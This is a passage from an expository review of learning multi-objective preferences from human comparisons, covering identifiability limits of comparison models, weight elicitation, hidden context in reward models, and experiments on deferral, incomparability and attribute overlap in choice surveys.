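The four-outcome model MOBT doesn't require strict dominance, so it needs a separate analysis. It uses only two quantities for each pair, the total of the differences and their spread across objectives. With two objectives, these determine the two differences but not which objective each belongs to. For example, if the differences total −2 and are 8 apart, they must be 3 and −5. With three objectives, the same two quantities generally aren't enough to determine all three differences.

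Drago and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this intuition by describing what a program could learn from unlimited answers. For any number of objectives, it recovers the total score of every drive. (MOBT has no separate weights, so if a person counts safety double, the model doubles the safety scores.) With two objectives, it also recovers the objectives themselves, except for their labels and one unknown scale. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

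Suppose the three drives also have comfort scores. The table gives their true scores next to a set that a program could learn instead.

| Drive | True speed, safety, comfort | Alternative scores | Total of either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 2, 6, 7 | 15 |
| B | 5, 9, 4 | 7, 3, 8 | 18 |
| C | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 |

Each alternative score is twice the drive's average minus the true score. This preserves each drive's total and the spread of the differences between any two drives, so MOBT assigns each of the four answers the same probability under both sets of scores. But A dominates C in the true scores, while in the alternative scores A is one point worse than C on the first objective and two points better on each of the other two.

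Geometrically, the alternative is a half-turn around the line where all three objectives are equal, and any other angle works too. Asking about more drives doesn't help, because the same turn applies to all of them, much as rotating a map leaves every distance between towns unchanged. It follows from the theorem that with d objectives these rotations have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, which is none with two objectives, one with three, six with five and 36 with ten.

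Some of this ambiguity comes from the formula rather than the four answers. A person who followed dominance strictly would prefer A to C under the true scores and call them incomparable under the alternative ones, so a model of that person could distinguish the two sets of scores. Drago and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that any model with four answers can recover only a limited number of objectives. A better formula might gain little when there are many objectives, since the counts for strict dominance suggest that almost every answer would be "incomparable".

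The unknown scale is a problem even with two objectives. Suppose the program estimates that A differs from B by 1 and −3 instead of 3 and −5. The total is still −2, but the gap between the two differences is half as large. If the program also doubles γ, MOBT's sensitivity to conflict, its predictions don't change. So the same answers could come from someone who sees a large conflict and tolerates it or from someone who sees a small one and minds it more. The labels are easier to determine. Because A and C differ only in speed, the learned objective on which they differ must be speed.

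These results assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time or the gap to a cyclist. With k features, the theorem also requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between paired drives, which is 55 for ten features and 1,275 for fifty. Recovering a single overall score takes only k independent differences. Some pairs must also differ in the same way but by different amounts, so that the program can separate conflict between objectives from a general habit of answering "incomparable".

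### The number of answers and the quality of the policies

Real datasets are finite, and the upper limit that Drago and colleagues put on the error depends on the number of objectives as well as on N, the number of answers. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the true and predicted probabilities of the answers agree. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for the best-fitting model is

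R × Λ × d^1.5 × k / √N

where R limits the size of the model's parameters and Λ the size of the feature differences. To hold this limit steady, N must grow with d³ and k². Going from two objectives to three takes about 3.4 times as many answers, and going from two to ten takes 125 times as many. A developer may need far fewer.

The part of the error that more data can't remove, which arises when training gets stuck, has a limit proportional to

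γ × R × Λ × √(dk) × share of "incomparable" answers

Two of these factors tend to grow with the number of objectives, √d and the share of "incomparable" answers.

With two objectives, the procedure that avoids this error guesses which drive in each "incomparable" pair is better on the first objective. Each combination of guesses leaves a convex problem to solve. The procedure needs to try only the combinations that some weighted sum of the features could produce, but there can still be many. For 100 "incomparable" answers, there can be up to 4,951 convex problems with three features and about 3.9 million with five.

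Both limits apply to the predicted answers, not to the objectives behind them. A program that learned the alternative scores for A, B and C would predict new answers as well as one that learned the true scores, so testing it on held-out answers can't reveal the mistake.

The mistake does not matter if the developer only maximises the learned total, because a policy that does so also maximises the true total, at any number of objectives. It can matter when the developer changes the weights, for example to offer a faster or a gentler car. Suppose the program uses the alternative scores to choose between A and C. If it puts more than two thirds of the weight on the first learned objective and splits the rest equally, it picks C, even though A dominates C.

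Drago and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the weights are close enough to equal. With two objectives, this safe region covers all possible weights. The radius in their theorem implies that it covers about 60% of them with three objectives, 13% with five and 0.06% with ten. Outside the region, they have a weaker guarantee for three objectives. Another policy could beat the chosen one on all three at once, but by no more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. They describe their guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives.

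Even safe policies may not cover the whole Pareto front. The developer has to fix γ in advance, and setting it too high shrinks the learned gaps between objectives. If γ is twice its true value and there are two objectives, moving the learned speed weight from 0 to 1 moves the true weight only from 0.25 to 0.75, so the developer would never see the car that suits someone who puts 90% of the weight on speed.

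### Learning only the weights

The problem becomes much easier if the program can already compute how every policy scores on each objective and lacks only the person's weights. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give a procedure for this case:

1. The program computes the best policy for each objective. The person compares these policies to find a favourite, which takes d − 1 questions.
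2. The program computes further policies that trade off the objectives in different ways, without asking anything.
3. It compares each of them with the favourite, and mixes the better of the two with a chance of doing nothing until the person can't tell which they prefer.
4. Each of these balance points gives an equation, and the program solves the equations for the weights.

Take one policy that always produces drive A and another that always produces B, with only speed and safety in play. A person with equal weights values them at 6 and 7, so B is the favourite. The program offers A against a 75% chance of B and otherwise no trip. The gamble is worth 5.25, so the person takes A. At 87.5% it is worth 6.125, and the person takes the gamble. By repeatedly halving the interval, the program arrives at about 86%, or 6/7. If w is the weight on speed, it now knows that

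8w + 4(1 − w) = 6/7 × (5w + 9(1 − w))

and only w = 0.5 fits. Seven questions are enough to narrow the probability to within one percentage point.

The number of questions grows in proportion to d × log(d/ε), where d is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in value that the person can notice. With ε = 0.01 and base-2 logarithms, the expression is about 15 for two objectives, 25 for three, 45 for five and 100 for ten. The number of questions is this value multiplied by an unspecified constant.

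How finely the person can tell options apart limits the result more than the number of questions does. Shao and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall from the best one is at most proportional to the cube root of ε, the smallest difference the person can notice. Halving this bound requires a person who can notice differences one-eighth as large. In their basic procedure, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives, d. In a variant that requires the developer to choose one setting in advance, it grows as d^(13/6) instead, or about 33-fold from two objectives to ten.

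The questions are hard to answer. Few people could judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so Shao and colleagues represent each policy by at most d + 1 example trips, each with a probability. In their example, a route to the airport takes 40 minutes with 90% probability and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. With ten objectives, comparing two policies could involve 22 trips. Showing a few random trips would be simpler but usually leave out rare crashes, which may be all that a cautious person cares about.

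The procedure also assumes that doing nothing scores zero on every objective, which does not fit safety well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. And it assumes that people never misjudge differences larger than ε. One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the interval. The answer "indistinguishable" means that two policies have nearly equal totals, so someone who finds them incomparable has no way to say so.

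### When the deciding objective changes between answers

Both approaches assume that the person combines the objectives in the same way every time. But someone may judge one pair by speed and the next by safety, or a developer may pool answers from people who care about different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such answers ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score.

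A Borda count doesn't reflect the size of a win. Suppose 60% of answers depend only on speed and 40% only on safety. Option A scores 8 on speed and 4 on safety, B scores 5 and 9, and C scores 5 and 4. Counting a tie as half a win, A beats B 60% of the time and C 80% of the time, an average of 70%. B averages 55%, so the model ranks A first. But B has the higher average score when speed and safety are weighted by the same 60% and 40%, at 6.6 to A's 6.4. B's five-point lead on safety outweighs A's three-point lead on speed, but the answers don't record the size of either lead.

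The ranking can also change when the developer adds other drives. For example, drive D scores 3 for speed and 6 for safety. A beats D 60% of the time and B always beats it, so adding D lowers A's average to 67% and raises B's to 70%. The model then ranks B first, although people's preferences between A and B haven't changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone. The ranking can be recovered when hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Careless mistakes might add noise of this kind, but a change of objective doesn't, because switching from speed to safety lowers A's score by four points and raises B's by four.

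This seems to contradict the theorem that four answers recover the total for any number of objectives, but the two make different assumptions about the person. Drago and colleagues assume that every objective affects every answer and that the noise has a known form. If people attend to one objective at a time, even the total may be wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in real data using HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both combined, without labeling the combined data by objective. They counted how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

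| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The last two columns come from a method that learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of one score. One version describes the range with a bell curve, the other with a set of fixed score levels. r² is the share of variation in the scores that the responses themselves account for, so a low value suggests hidden context. In both versions, r² fell when the researchers combined the halves.

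The measure would be hard to use without a baseline, because 0.53 indicates two objectives in one version and a single objective in the other. It also doesn't identify the hidden objective, but it can make a model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the categorical version preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of cases instead of 32.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. If the developer has recorded which objective each rater used, training a separate model for each objective is a more direct solution.

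### What restores the missing information

Asking for a verdict on each objective removes the rotation problem, because the program can fit speed, safety and comfort separately. A pair judged on ten independent objectives can yield ten bits instead of one. But 1,000 such pairs take 10,000 judgements, and the developer still has to find the weights. People also have to understand each objective as the developer intends, and judge safety without letting speed influence them.

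Stated weights provide the missing information in another way. Drago and colleagues cite a method by Ni Mu, Yao Luan and Qing-Shan Jia that shows a person two behaviours together with a weighting of the objectives. Suppose that, from many answers, the program learns that A leads B by 1.4 when speed has a weight of 0.8, and trails by 3.4 when speed has a weight of 0.2. Two equations then give the two differences:

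0.8 × δ₁ + 0.2 × δ₂ = 1.4

0.2 × δ₁ + 0.8 × δ₂ = −3.4

The solution is δ₁ = 3 and δ₂ = −5. With d objectives, the program needs at least d different weightings, so this format takes at least as many questions as separate verdicts. The person also has to do the arithmetic that makes stated weights demanding, unless a question puts 100% of the weight on one objective, which makes it a separate verdict on that objective.

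Full rankings help with hidden context, but not with a single person who always uses the same weights. Take a fast, risky drive E, a slow, safe drive G and a drive F that falls between them on both. If half of all people judge by speed and half by safety, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank the drives F, E, G and the other half G, E, F. Pairwise answers can't distinguish these two populations, but full rankings can, because F is always in the middle in the first and E is always in the middle in the second. This works only if each person keeps all the drives in mind and sticks to one objective for the whole ranking. The program also has to work out which objective each person used.

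People can also mark the part of a drive that decided their verdict, such as the moment when the car passes the cyclist. "B, because of safety" shows that B is better on safety, but not how it compares on the other objectives. With ten objectives, this leaves 512 of 1,024 patterns, whereas the verdict alone leaves 1,023. Marks can also link features to objectives. If the gap to the cyclist affects only safety, most of the rotated scores no longer fit. With three objectives, one such fact leaves open only which of the other two objectives is which. Reaching the same point with ten objectives takes eight such facts, each about a different objective.

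Marking the moment that decided a verdict adds little work when the reason is obvious to the person. But someone who preferred B on a general impression may have no decisive moment to mark, and may pick the cyclist because it is the easiest reason to point to.

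## Laboratory experiments on conflict between objectives and declining to choose

A program can use an "incomparable" label only if people give it when objectives conflict and keep "equally good" for pairs in which they see no difference worth choosing over. MOBT assumes people do this. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested parts of this assumption with flats, headphones and gift cards. In most of their experiments, people could decline to choose but couldn't say why, so the researchers had to infer the reason from other answers.

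### Putting off a purchase

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. He would gladly have bought either if it had been the only one there. A person who gives each option a single score can't behave like this, because a second encyclopedia doesn't lower the score of the first.

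Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people are more likely to put off a decision, look for further options or take the default when conflict is high. They reported more deferral when each of two options was better in some respect than when people saw only one option, or two options where one dominated the other. The extra work of reading about a second option can't explain the difference from the dominated case, because people saw two options there too. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Ravi Dhar, 1997) also reported more deferral with two options than with one, and linked it to how close the options were in attractiveness.

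Two options can be close overall because they are nearly identical or because large opposing advantages cancel out, so closeness is not the same as conflict. People might defer in either case, so a deferral doesn't show which label they would have given.

The evidence linking conflict to deferral is also weaker than it once looked. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Some repeated the original experiments, and others tested the same idea in a different way. The results cast doubt on the earlier findings, including Luce's 1998 report that hard trade-offs lead to more deferral than easy ones. Evangelidis and colleagues think a robust link has yet to be shown.

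Shoppers have many reasons for not buying today, such as hoping for a better price elsewhere, and these could hide an effect of conflict. But annotators also have many reasons for skipping a pair, so a developer can't safely treat a skip as a sign of conflict. An experimenter who wants to find out when people call options incomparable has to offer them that answer.

### Conflict between rent and distance

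In *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) showed people pairs of options in which each was better on one criterion, and varied how large the opposing advantages were. Some participants could state only a preference or indifference, while others could also decline to compare the two by answering "incomparable". When the opposing advantages were large, participants who could answer "incomparable" did so more often, and those who couldn't answered "indifferent" more often.

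In *Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel*, Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk (2010) designed an experiment that varies conflict between objectives while holding overall value steady. The options were flats described by rent and by distance from places the person cared about. The intended participants were engineering students at the Ecole Centrale Paris, who were looking for somewhere to live during an internship.

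1. Each student compares pairs of flats and either picks one or says that they're equally good. The questions seem unrelated, but they belong to several interleaved sequences that home in on flats of equal value.
2. From these answers the researchers draw three indifference curves for each student, which are lines joining flats that the student values equally.
3. The student then compares new pairs in random order. Half the students can now also answer "incomparable", and the computer records how long each answer takes.

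Suppose a student values three flats equally: one at €600 a month and 30 minutes away, one at €660 and 20 minutes, and one at €780 and 5 minutes. Choosing between the flats at €600 and €660 involves a small conflict, while choosing between those at €600 and €780 involves a large one. The researchers predicted that participants would answer more slowly and choose "incomparable" more often when the conflict was larger, and that they would answer faster and choose "incomparable" less often as the difference in overall value grew.

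MOBT similarly predicts that people will use the label "incomparable" more as conflict grows. With the settings used earlier (α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0.5), the label's probability is 30% for differences of (1, −1), 64% for (3, −3) and 88% for (5, −5). When the label isn't available, MOBT reduces to Davidson's model of ties, which gives "equally good" a probability of 58% for all three pairs because the differences in each sum to zero. But the 2012 participants used "indifferent" more as conflict grew. If overall value stayed level across their pairs, as in the earlier design, neither Davidson's model nor Rao and Kupper's can explain this.

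The finding supports the worry that people who have only a tie button use it to report conflict. It also suggests that these false ties are most common where the conflict is greatest. A program that treats every tie as an exact balance would then learn the trade-off between speed and safety from the pairs people were least sure about.

Deparis and colleagues counted as incomplete both a refusal to compare two options and an inability to compare them with confidence. But someone who leans toward the cheaper flat without being sure has a weak preference, which the theory doesn't treat as incomparability. This makes the result harder to interpret, because large conflicts could raise the number of people who are hesitant as well as the number who see no answer, and both groups would press the same button.

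### Filling in the missing rent

If people can't rank two flats, asking for the exact rent that would make them equal may not help. In a *matching* task, a student sees the rent and distance of one flat, say €600 and 30 minutes away, but only the distance of another, say 10 minutes away. The student fills in the rent that would make the two equally good, perhaps €720. The researcher then sets the nearer flat's rent at €720, blanks out the farther flat's rent and asks again. A consistent student would write €600.

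Deparis and others used this double task in *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* (2015). People's forward and backward answers differed in a consistent direction, and the gap grew with the size of the advantage they had to offset. The gap was also larger when both questions asked how much worse an option could become than when both asked for an improvement.

Suppose the student writes €570 on the way back. When the farther flat's price is between €570 and €600, they have no settled view about which flat is better. A person with a range of acceptable weights would show this kind of gap. For differences of (x, −x), a speed weight w gives a total of x(2w − 1), so a given range of weights produces a range of totals that widens in proportion to x. This would explain both the wider gap in matching and the greater use of "incomparable" for large conflicts. But the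 gap's systematic direction suggests that bias also contributes, for example if people always demand extra compensation for a loss.

The estimated weights depend on how the question is asked, which is a practical problem for developers. The procedure of Shao and colleagues, which looks for points where a person is exactly indifferent, could have the same problem, and the bias would be largest for the policies that differ most.

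### Whether the option to defer makes choices more consistent

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people's choices often form cycles when they force themselves to choose between incomparable options. If so, people should contradict themselves less when they can decline to choose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of St Andrews, analysing the choices of 161 people in one and 121 in the other.

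Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets drawn from five models. The prices were similar, but some models had better-known brands and others had better features. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, and the other could instead press "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who then had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second, out of starting money of £7 or £8. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

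About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred at nearly half of their menus. The table pools the two experiments. A contradiction means choosing one headset over another from one menu and making the opposite choice from a different menu.

| Share of participants | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | 57% | 71% |
| No contradictions, minus the share expected from random choices | 57% | 61% |
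| No contradictions, most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| No contradictions, least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

The top row favors people who answer fewer questions, because they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Someone who defers at every menu is perfectly consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this by simulating people who chose at random, but only from the menus that a given participant had answered. Random choices from all 26 menus are consistent about once in 2.83 billion tries, but random choices from the menus answered by the group that could defer are consistent about 10% of the time on average, because some participants answered very few. Subtracting these rates gives the second row and reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to four. The standard error of the difference is about six points for groups of 128 and 154 people, so a four-point gap could easily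 be due to chance.

The correction accounts for how many menus people skipped but not for how hard those menus were. Every menu is equally hard for simulated random choosers, but real people probably skip menus where two headsets are closely matched and mistakes are most likely. Leaving out those menus would make the remaining choices look better even if nobody gave them any more thought.

The lower rows group participants by their answers to a questionnaire with statements such as "I find it easy to make decisions". The option to defer made almost no difference to the most decisive people, but among the least decisive, the share without contradictions was 78% with the option and 47% without it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues read this as evidence that some people have incomplete preferences and contradict themselves when forced to choose. Skipping hard menus would produce the same pattern, since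 indecisive people find more menus hard.

One way to distinguish between the explanations is to look at people who could defer but never did. If having the option encourages better answers, these people should answer better too. Georgios Gerasimou, one of the four researchers, collected suitable data for *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. His 282 participants each saw 50 menus of two to four bundles. Each bundle held two £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets and coffee shops. Again, one group had to choose and the other could defer for a small fee. This time, people could tick as many bundles as they liked, and anyone who ticked them all received one at random if the computer drew that menu.

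Gerasimou excluded nine people who always deferred or always ticked everything. Of the rest, 3.6% of those who had to choose were perfectly consistent, against 12.6% of those who could defer. He reports that the advantage held up under the same correction for skipped menus. But the 69 people who actually deferred account for nearly all of it:

| Group | Perfectly consistent | Answers that don't fit a single ranking, average |
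|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (138 people) | 3.6% | 10.8 of 50 |
| Could defer but never did (66) | 4.5% | 11.4 |
| Deferred at least once (69) | 20% | 6.8 |

The people who never used the option did no better than those who didn't have it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a further experiment with 15 pairs of lotteries. People who deferred were more consistent than everyone else, but the whole group that could defer didn't differ significantly from the group that had to choose. These results fit the view that a skip button improves a dataset by removing hard comparisons and does little for the answers that remain, but they don't prove it, because people who never defer may be unusual in other ways. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent as the session went on, which would make a skip button less useful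 for annotators who judge pairs all day.

### Reasons for declining that have nothing to do with conflict

The first headset experiment also included five menus with only one headset each. Of the 147 people who passed the quiz and could defer, 58 (39%) deferred at one or more of these menus, although they had nothing to compare and the fee gained them nothing. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis and report that the results are stronger if they stay in. But these deferrals clearly show that the "not now" button measures more than incomparability.

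Some participants may have deferred because they wanted more information. In the first experiment, they knew they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so paying £1 to wait might have been sensible. In the second, they could learn nothing new but deferred about as often, on an average of 4.8 menus compared with 3.8 in the first. Missing information therefore can't explain all of the deferrals, though the lower fee in the second experiment makes the two averages hard to compare.

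Deferral in the gift-card experiment also fits poorly with strict dominance, because it fell from 12% of menus with two bundles to 7% with three and 4% with four. If people deferred whenever no bundle was best in every respect, they should have deferred more often from larger menus. With two independent objectives, for example, the chance that one option is best on both is one half in a menu of two and one quarter in a menu of four. The layout may partly explain the fall, because people often had to scroll down to find the button for deferring. They could also tick several bundles instead of deferring.

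### Inferring indifference and indecision from choices

For each person, Gerasimou looked for which of three rules fitted their answers after discarding the fewest. Under the first, the person can rank all the bundles, with ties, and ticks every bundle that shares the top rank. Under *dominant choice*, the person ticks only bundles that are at least as good as every other on the menu, and defers if there is none. Under *undominated choice*, the person ticks every bundle that no other beats.

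Ticking both X and Y means different things under these rules. Under dominant choice, it shows indifference, and deferring shows that the person can't compare them. Under undominated choice, a person ticks both in either case, so telling indifference from incomparability requires a third bundle, like drive A* in Eliaz and Ok's theory.

One of the three rules fitted 56% of participants well. For 35% it was a complete ranking, and for 21% it was one of the two rules for incomplete preferences. Nearly two thirds of that 21%, or about one participant in seven, had preferences that contained both indifference and indecision, so some people seem to treat the two differently. But this conclusion depends on choosing the right rule for each person, and no rule described the other 44% well.

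Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used the small-improvement idea more directly in 2006, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe. People could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both options open and decide a week later. Committing slightly improved the prize, so an indifferent person should have committed. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treated people who turned down both improvements as unable to compare the lottery with the cash. But these people might have liked keeping their options open, or expected their tastes to change during the week.

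Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, raise similar objections to the headset and gift-card experiments and avoid them by collecting all the answers at once. In each of 12 rounds, 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They answered three questions:

- What chance of winning a lottery would be as good as a bet on the left shape? They could give one number or a range, and within the range a random draw would decide between the lottery and the bet.
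- What chance would be as good as a bet on the right shape?
- Which shape do you bet on? They could also leave this to chance, in any proportion.

A person who thinks each shape is equally likely to be larger answers 50% twice, while one who can't settle on a probability might answer 40–60% twice. A cautious person with complete preferences may also give ranges to hedge, so ranges alone don't show that someone can't compare the bets. But a cautious person should be pessimistic about both bets, and Halevy and colleagues prove that, under a broad family of standard models, the upper ends of the two ranges can't add up to more than 100%. In rounds with at least one range, the upper ends added up to 126% on average.

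People gave a range in 41% of rounds. Their answers contradicted that family of models in 90% of those rounds. In 43% of them, or about one in six of all rounds, the answers contradicted even a much weaker theory, which assumes only complete preferences, a mild form of transitivity and no dislike of mixing. The researchers regard this as a conservative estimate, because answers that fit a complete preference don't prove that the person has one. Almost three quarters of participants contradicted the weaker theory at least once. The share was still 63% among those who answered at least four of the five quiz questions correctly on their first attempt, so the behaviour wasn't limited to a few confused people.

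Two of the rounds come closest to showing that people distinguish the labels. In one, participants compared two squares and only had to judge the length of a side. In the other, they compared two rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares and had to combine two lengths.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape, average | 58% | 55% |
| Answered 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
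| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Contradicted the weaker theory of complete preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median time to the last answer | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

The difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant, so a forced choice would have made the two pairs look almost the same. When people could give richer answers, they mostly called the squares a toss-up and mostly declined to put a single number on the rectangles. They thus reported two kinds of uncertainty that their bets alone would not have shown.

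This evidence concerns beliefs, though, rather than conflicting objectives. Everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, and measuring the shapes would have shown which one that was. Participants also had training, a quiz and at least 45 seconds per round, and they moved sliders with money at stake. An annotator with a few seconds per clip may not use two similar-looking buttons as carefully.

These results and the 2012 experiment suggest that people can distinguish indifference from indecision to some extent when the format lets them. They don't show how often one person would give the same label again. A direct test could give annotators both an "equally good" and an "incomparable" button, include some near-identical pairs and some with a large known conflict, and repeat the questions a week later. The experimenter could also improve one option slightly. People who had said "equally good"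 should then prefer the improved option, but few of those who had said "incomparable" should.

### What response times show about effort

Most of these experiments were designed to study choices, and their evidence on effort comes from response times rather than workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX. Gerasimou's participants took about six seconds on average when they picked a single bundle and longer when they ticked several. Some of the extra time went on ticking boxes, so it doesn't all reflect harder thinking.

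Deferring takes one click however many bundles are on the menu, so its timing is easier to interpret. Deferrals took about 6 seconds with two bundles, 10 with three and 13 with four. People were apparently reading and comparing the bundles before they gave up, rather than using the button to finish early. A skipped comparison can therefore take as much annotator time as an answered one while producing less usable data.

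Slower participants were also less consistent, both when they had to choose and when they could defer. A clear preference may make people both faster and more consistent. Gerasimou's other explanations include differences in cognitive ability, and second thoughts that slow people down and lead them to reverse earlier choices. Extra time is therefore a poor sign of careful judgement. In *Difficult Decisions*, however, Halevy and colleagues treat longer times as a sign of deliberate thought. Participants spent a median of 42.5 seconds on rounds that contradicted the standard models and 31.0 seconds on the others, which at least makes it unlikely that they were rushing.

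*Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty* measured response time and error as people judged options described by several attributes. When an option's attributes conflicted more with one another, people took longer but still made larger errors. By this account, Drive A, with 8 for speed and 4 for safety, would be harder to rate than a drive with 6 for both, even on its own.

It is unclear whether an "incomparable" button would reduce this effort. In their 2010 design, Deparis and colleagues predicted that people would answer conflicting pairs faster if they had the button. The gift-card experiment is weak, indirect evidence against this, because people who could defer spent no less time on the choices they made than people who had to choose.

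## Experiments on how many attributes people can weigh

A developer can keep the forced choice and make the pairs easier to compare, instead of adding an "incomparable" button. Researchers in health, transport and environmental economics study how to make choices easier in *discrete choice experiments*, surveys that describe two or more options in a table and ask which one people prefer. Each row of the table is an *attribute*, such as pain or journey time, and shows each option's level, such as "slight" or "20 minutes". An attribute is like an objective on which someone has already scored the options.

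Most health surveys keep the table of attributes short. The 18 studies reviewed in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* typically used four to seven attributes, and none used more than ten. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, the plan for a global survey, lists 14 attributes that matter to patients but puts only four in each question. Designers chose these numbers based on what they think people can handle. To measure the effect of a longer or harder table, researchers have to randomly assign people to different tables and estimate how noisy their choices are.

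### How noise can look like weak preference

Researchers commonly estimate noise by adding a factor λ, called the *scale*, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × difference in value))

The higher λ is, the more reliably a person picks the option they value more. The standard deviation of the errors is proportional to 1/λ, and the *error variance* to 1/λ².

Suppose a point of speed is worth 0.4 to a passenger and a point of safety is worth 0.8. The passenger answers many comparisons when rested, with λ = 1, and many more when tired, with λ = 0.5.

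| | Picks a drive that is two points faster, otherwise equal | Picks a drive that is two points safer, otherwise equal | Estimated weights if λ is assumed to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 69% | 83% | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Tired | 60% | 69% | 0.2 and 0.4 |

The answers determine only the product of λ and each weight, so tiredness halves both estimates. Safety still counts twice as much as speed, and a car trained on either set of weights would make the same trade-offs. But a developer who compared the two sets could wrongly conclude that the passenger cares half as much about everything when tired.

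Random assignment lets researchers tell noise from weak preference. If they randomly divide a large sample into groups and give each group a different table, the groups should have the same preferences on average. Generally smaller weights in one group are then a sign of noise, as long as the table hasn't changed what people attend to.

### Holding some attributes equal

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, ran such an experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each person was asked to choose between two health states 21 times. The states had five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety), each with five levels. Two groups saw pairs that differed on all five attributes. The other three groups saw pairs with the same level on three attributes, called *attribute overlap*, which left two to compare.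 Some groups also had a visual aid, which either highlighted the rows that differed or used darker shades of purple for worse health problems.

| Attributes that differ | Visual aid | Quit during the choices | Relative consistency (λ) | "I could easily choose", 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | None | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| Five | Purple shading | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Two | None | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
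| Two | Highlighting | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Two | Purple shading | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Overlap alone raised λ by a third. Overlap with shading raised it by two thirds, so the error variance fell by 64%. For the same difference in value, a person who picks their preferred state 70% of the time in the hardest format would pick it 76% of the time with overlap alone and 80% of the time with overlap and shading.

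Shading alone reduced dropout but didn't make people's choices more consistent, so a lower dropout rate doesn't prove that the data are better. Dropout also depends on motivation. Jonker and colleagues report that only 1% quit a similar survey of 28 choices, which used a scientific panel instead of a commercial one and probably paid participants better.

People who quit were older and had less education on average. In the hardest format, 55% of them had a low level of education, compared with 32% of those who finished. If the people who quit would have given noisier answers, the experiment understates the benefit of the easier formats.

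Consistency didn't decline over the 21 choices in any group. When all five attributes differed, the first three choices were the least consistent, probably because people were still learning the task. A developer using complicated pairs might therefore get more from a few practice questions than from a shorter session. However, Jonker and colleagues interrupted the choices twice with background questions, which may have helped prevent fatigue.

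All five groups saw five attributes, so the experiment measured the effect of how many attributes differed, not how many were shown. On the number shown, Jonker and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2005 transport study by Sebastián Caussade and others. They recommend overlap partly because many surveys can't drop any attributes.

The drawback of overlap is that a choice gives no information about the relative importance of attributes that are equal in both options. If only two attributes can differ at a time, there are ten possible pairs among five attributes and 45 among ten. Jonker and colleagues suspect that holding three of five equal may be more than necessary. However, overlap reduces credit-assignment ambiguity, since an objective on which two drives are equal can't have decided the answer. It also makes someone who normally looks only at pain consider something else when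 pain is the same in both states.

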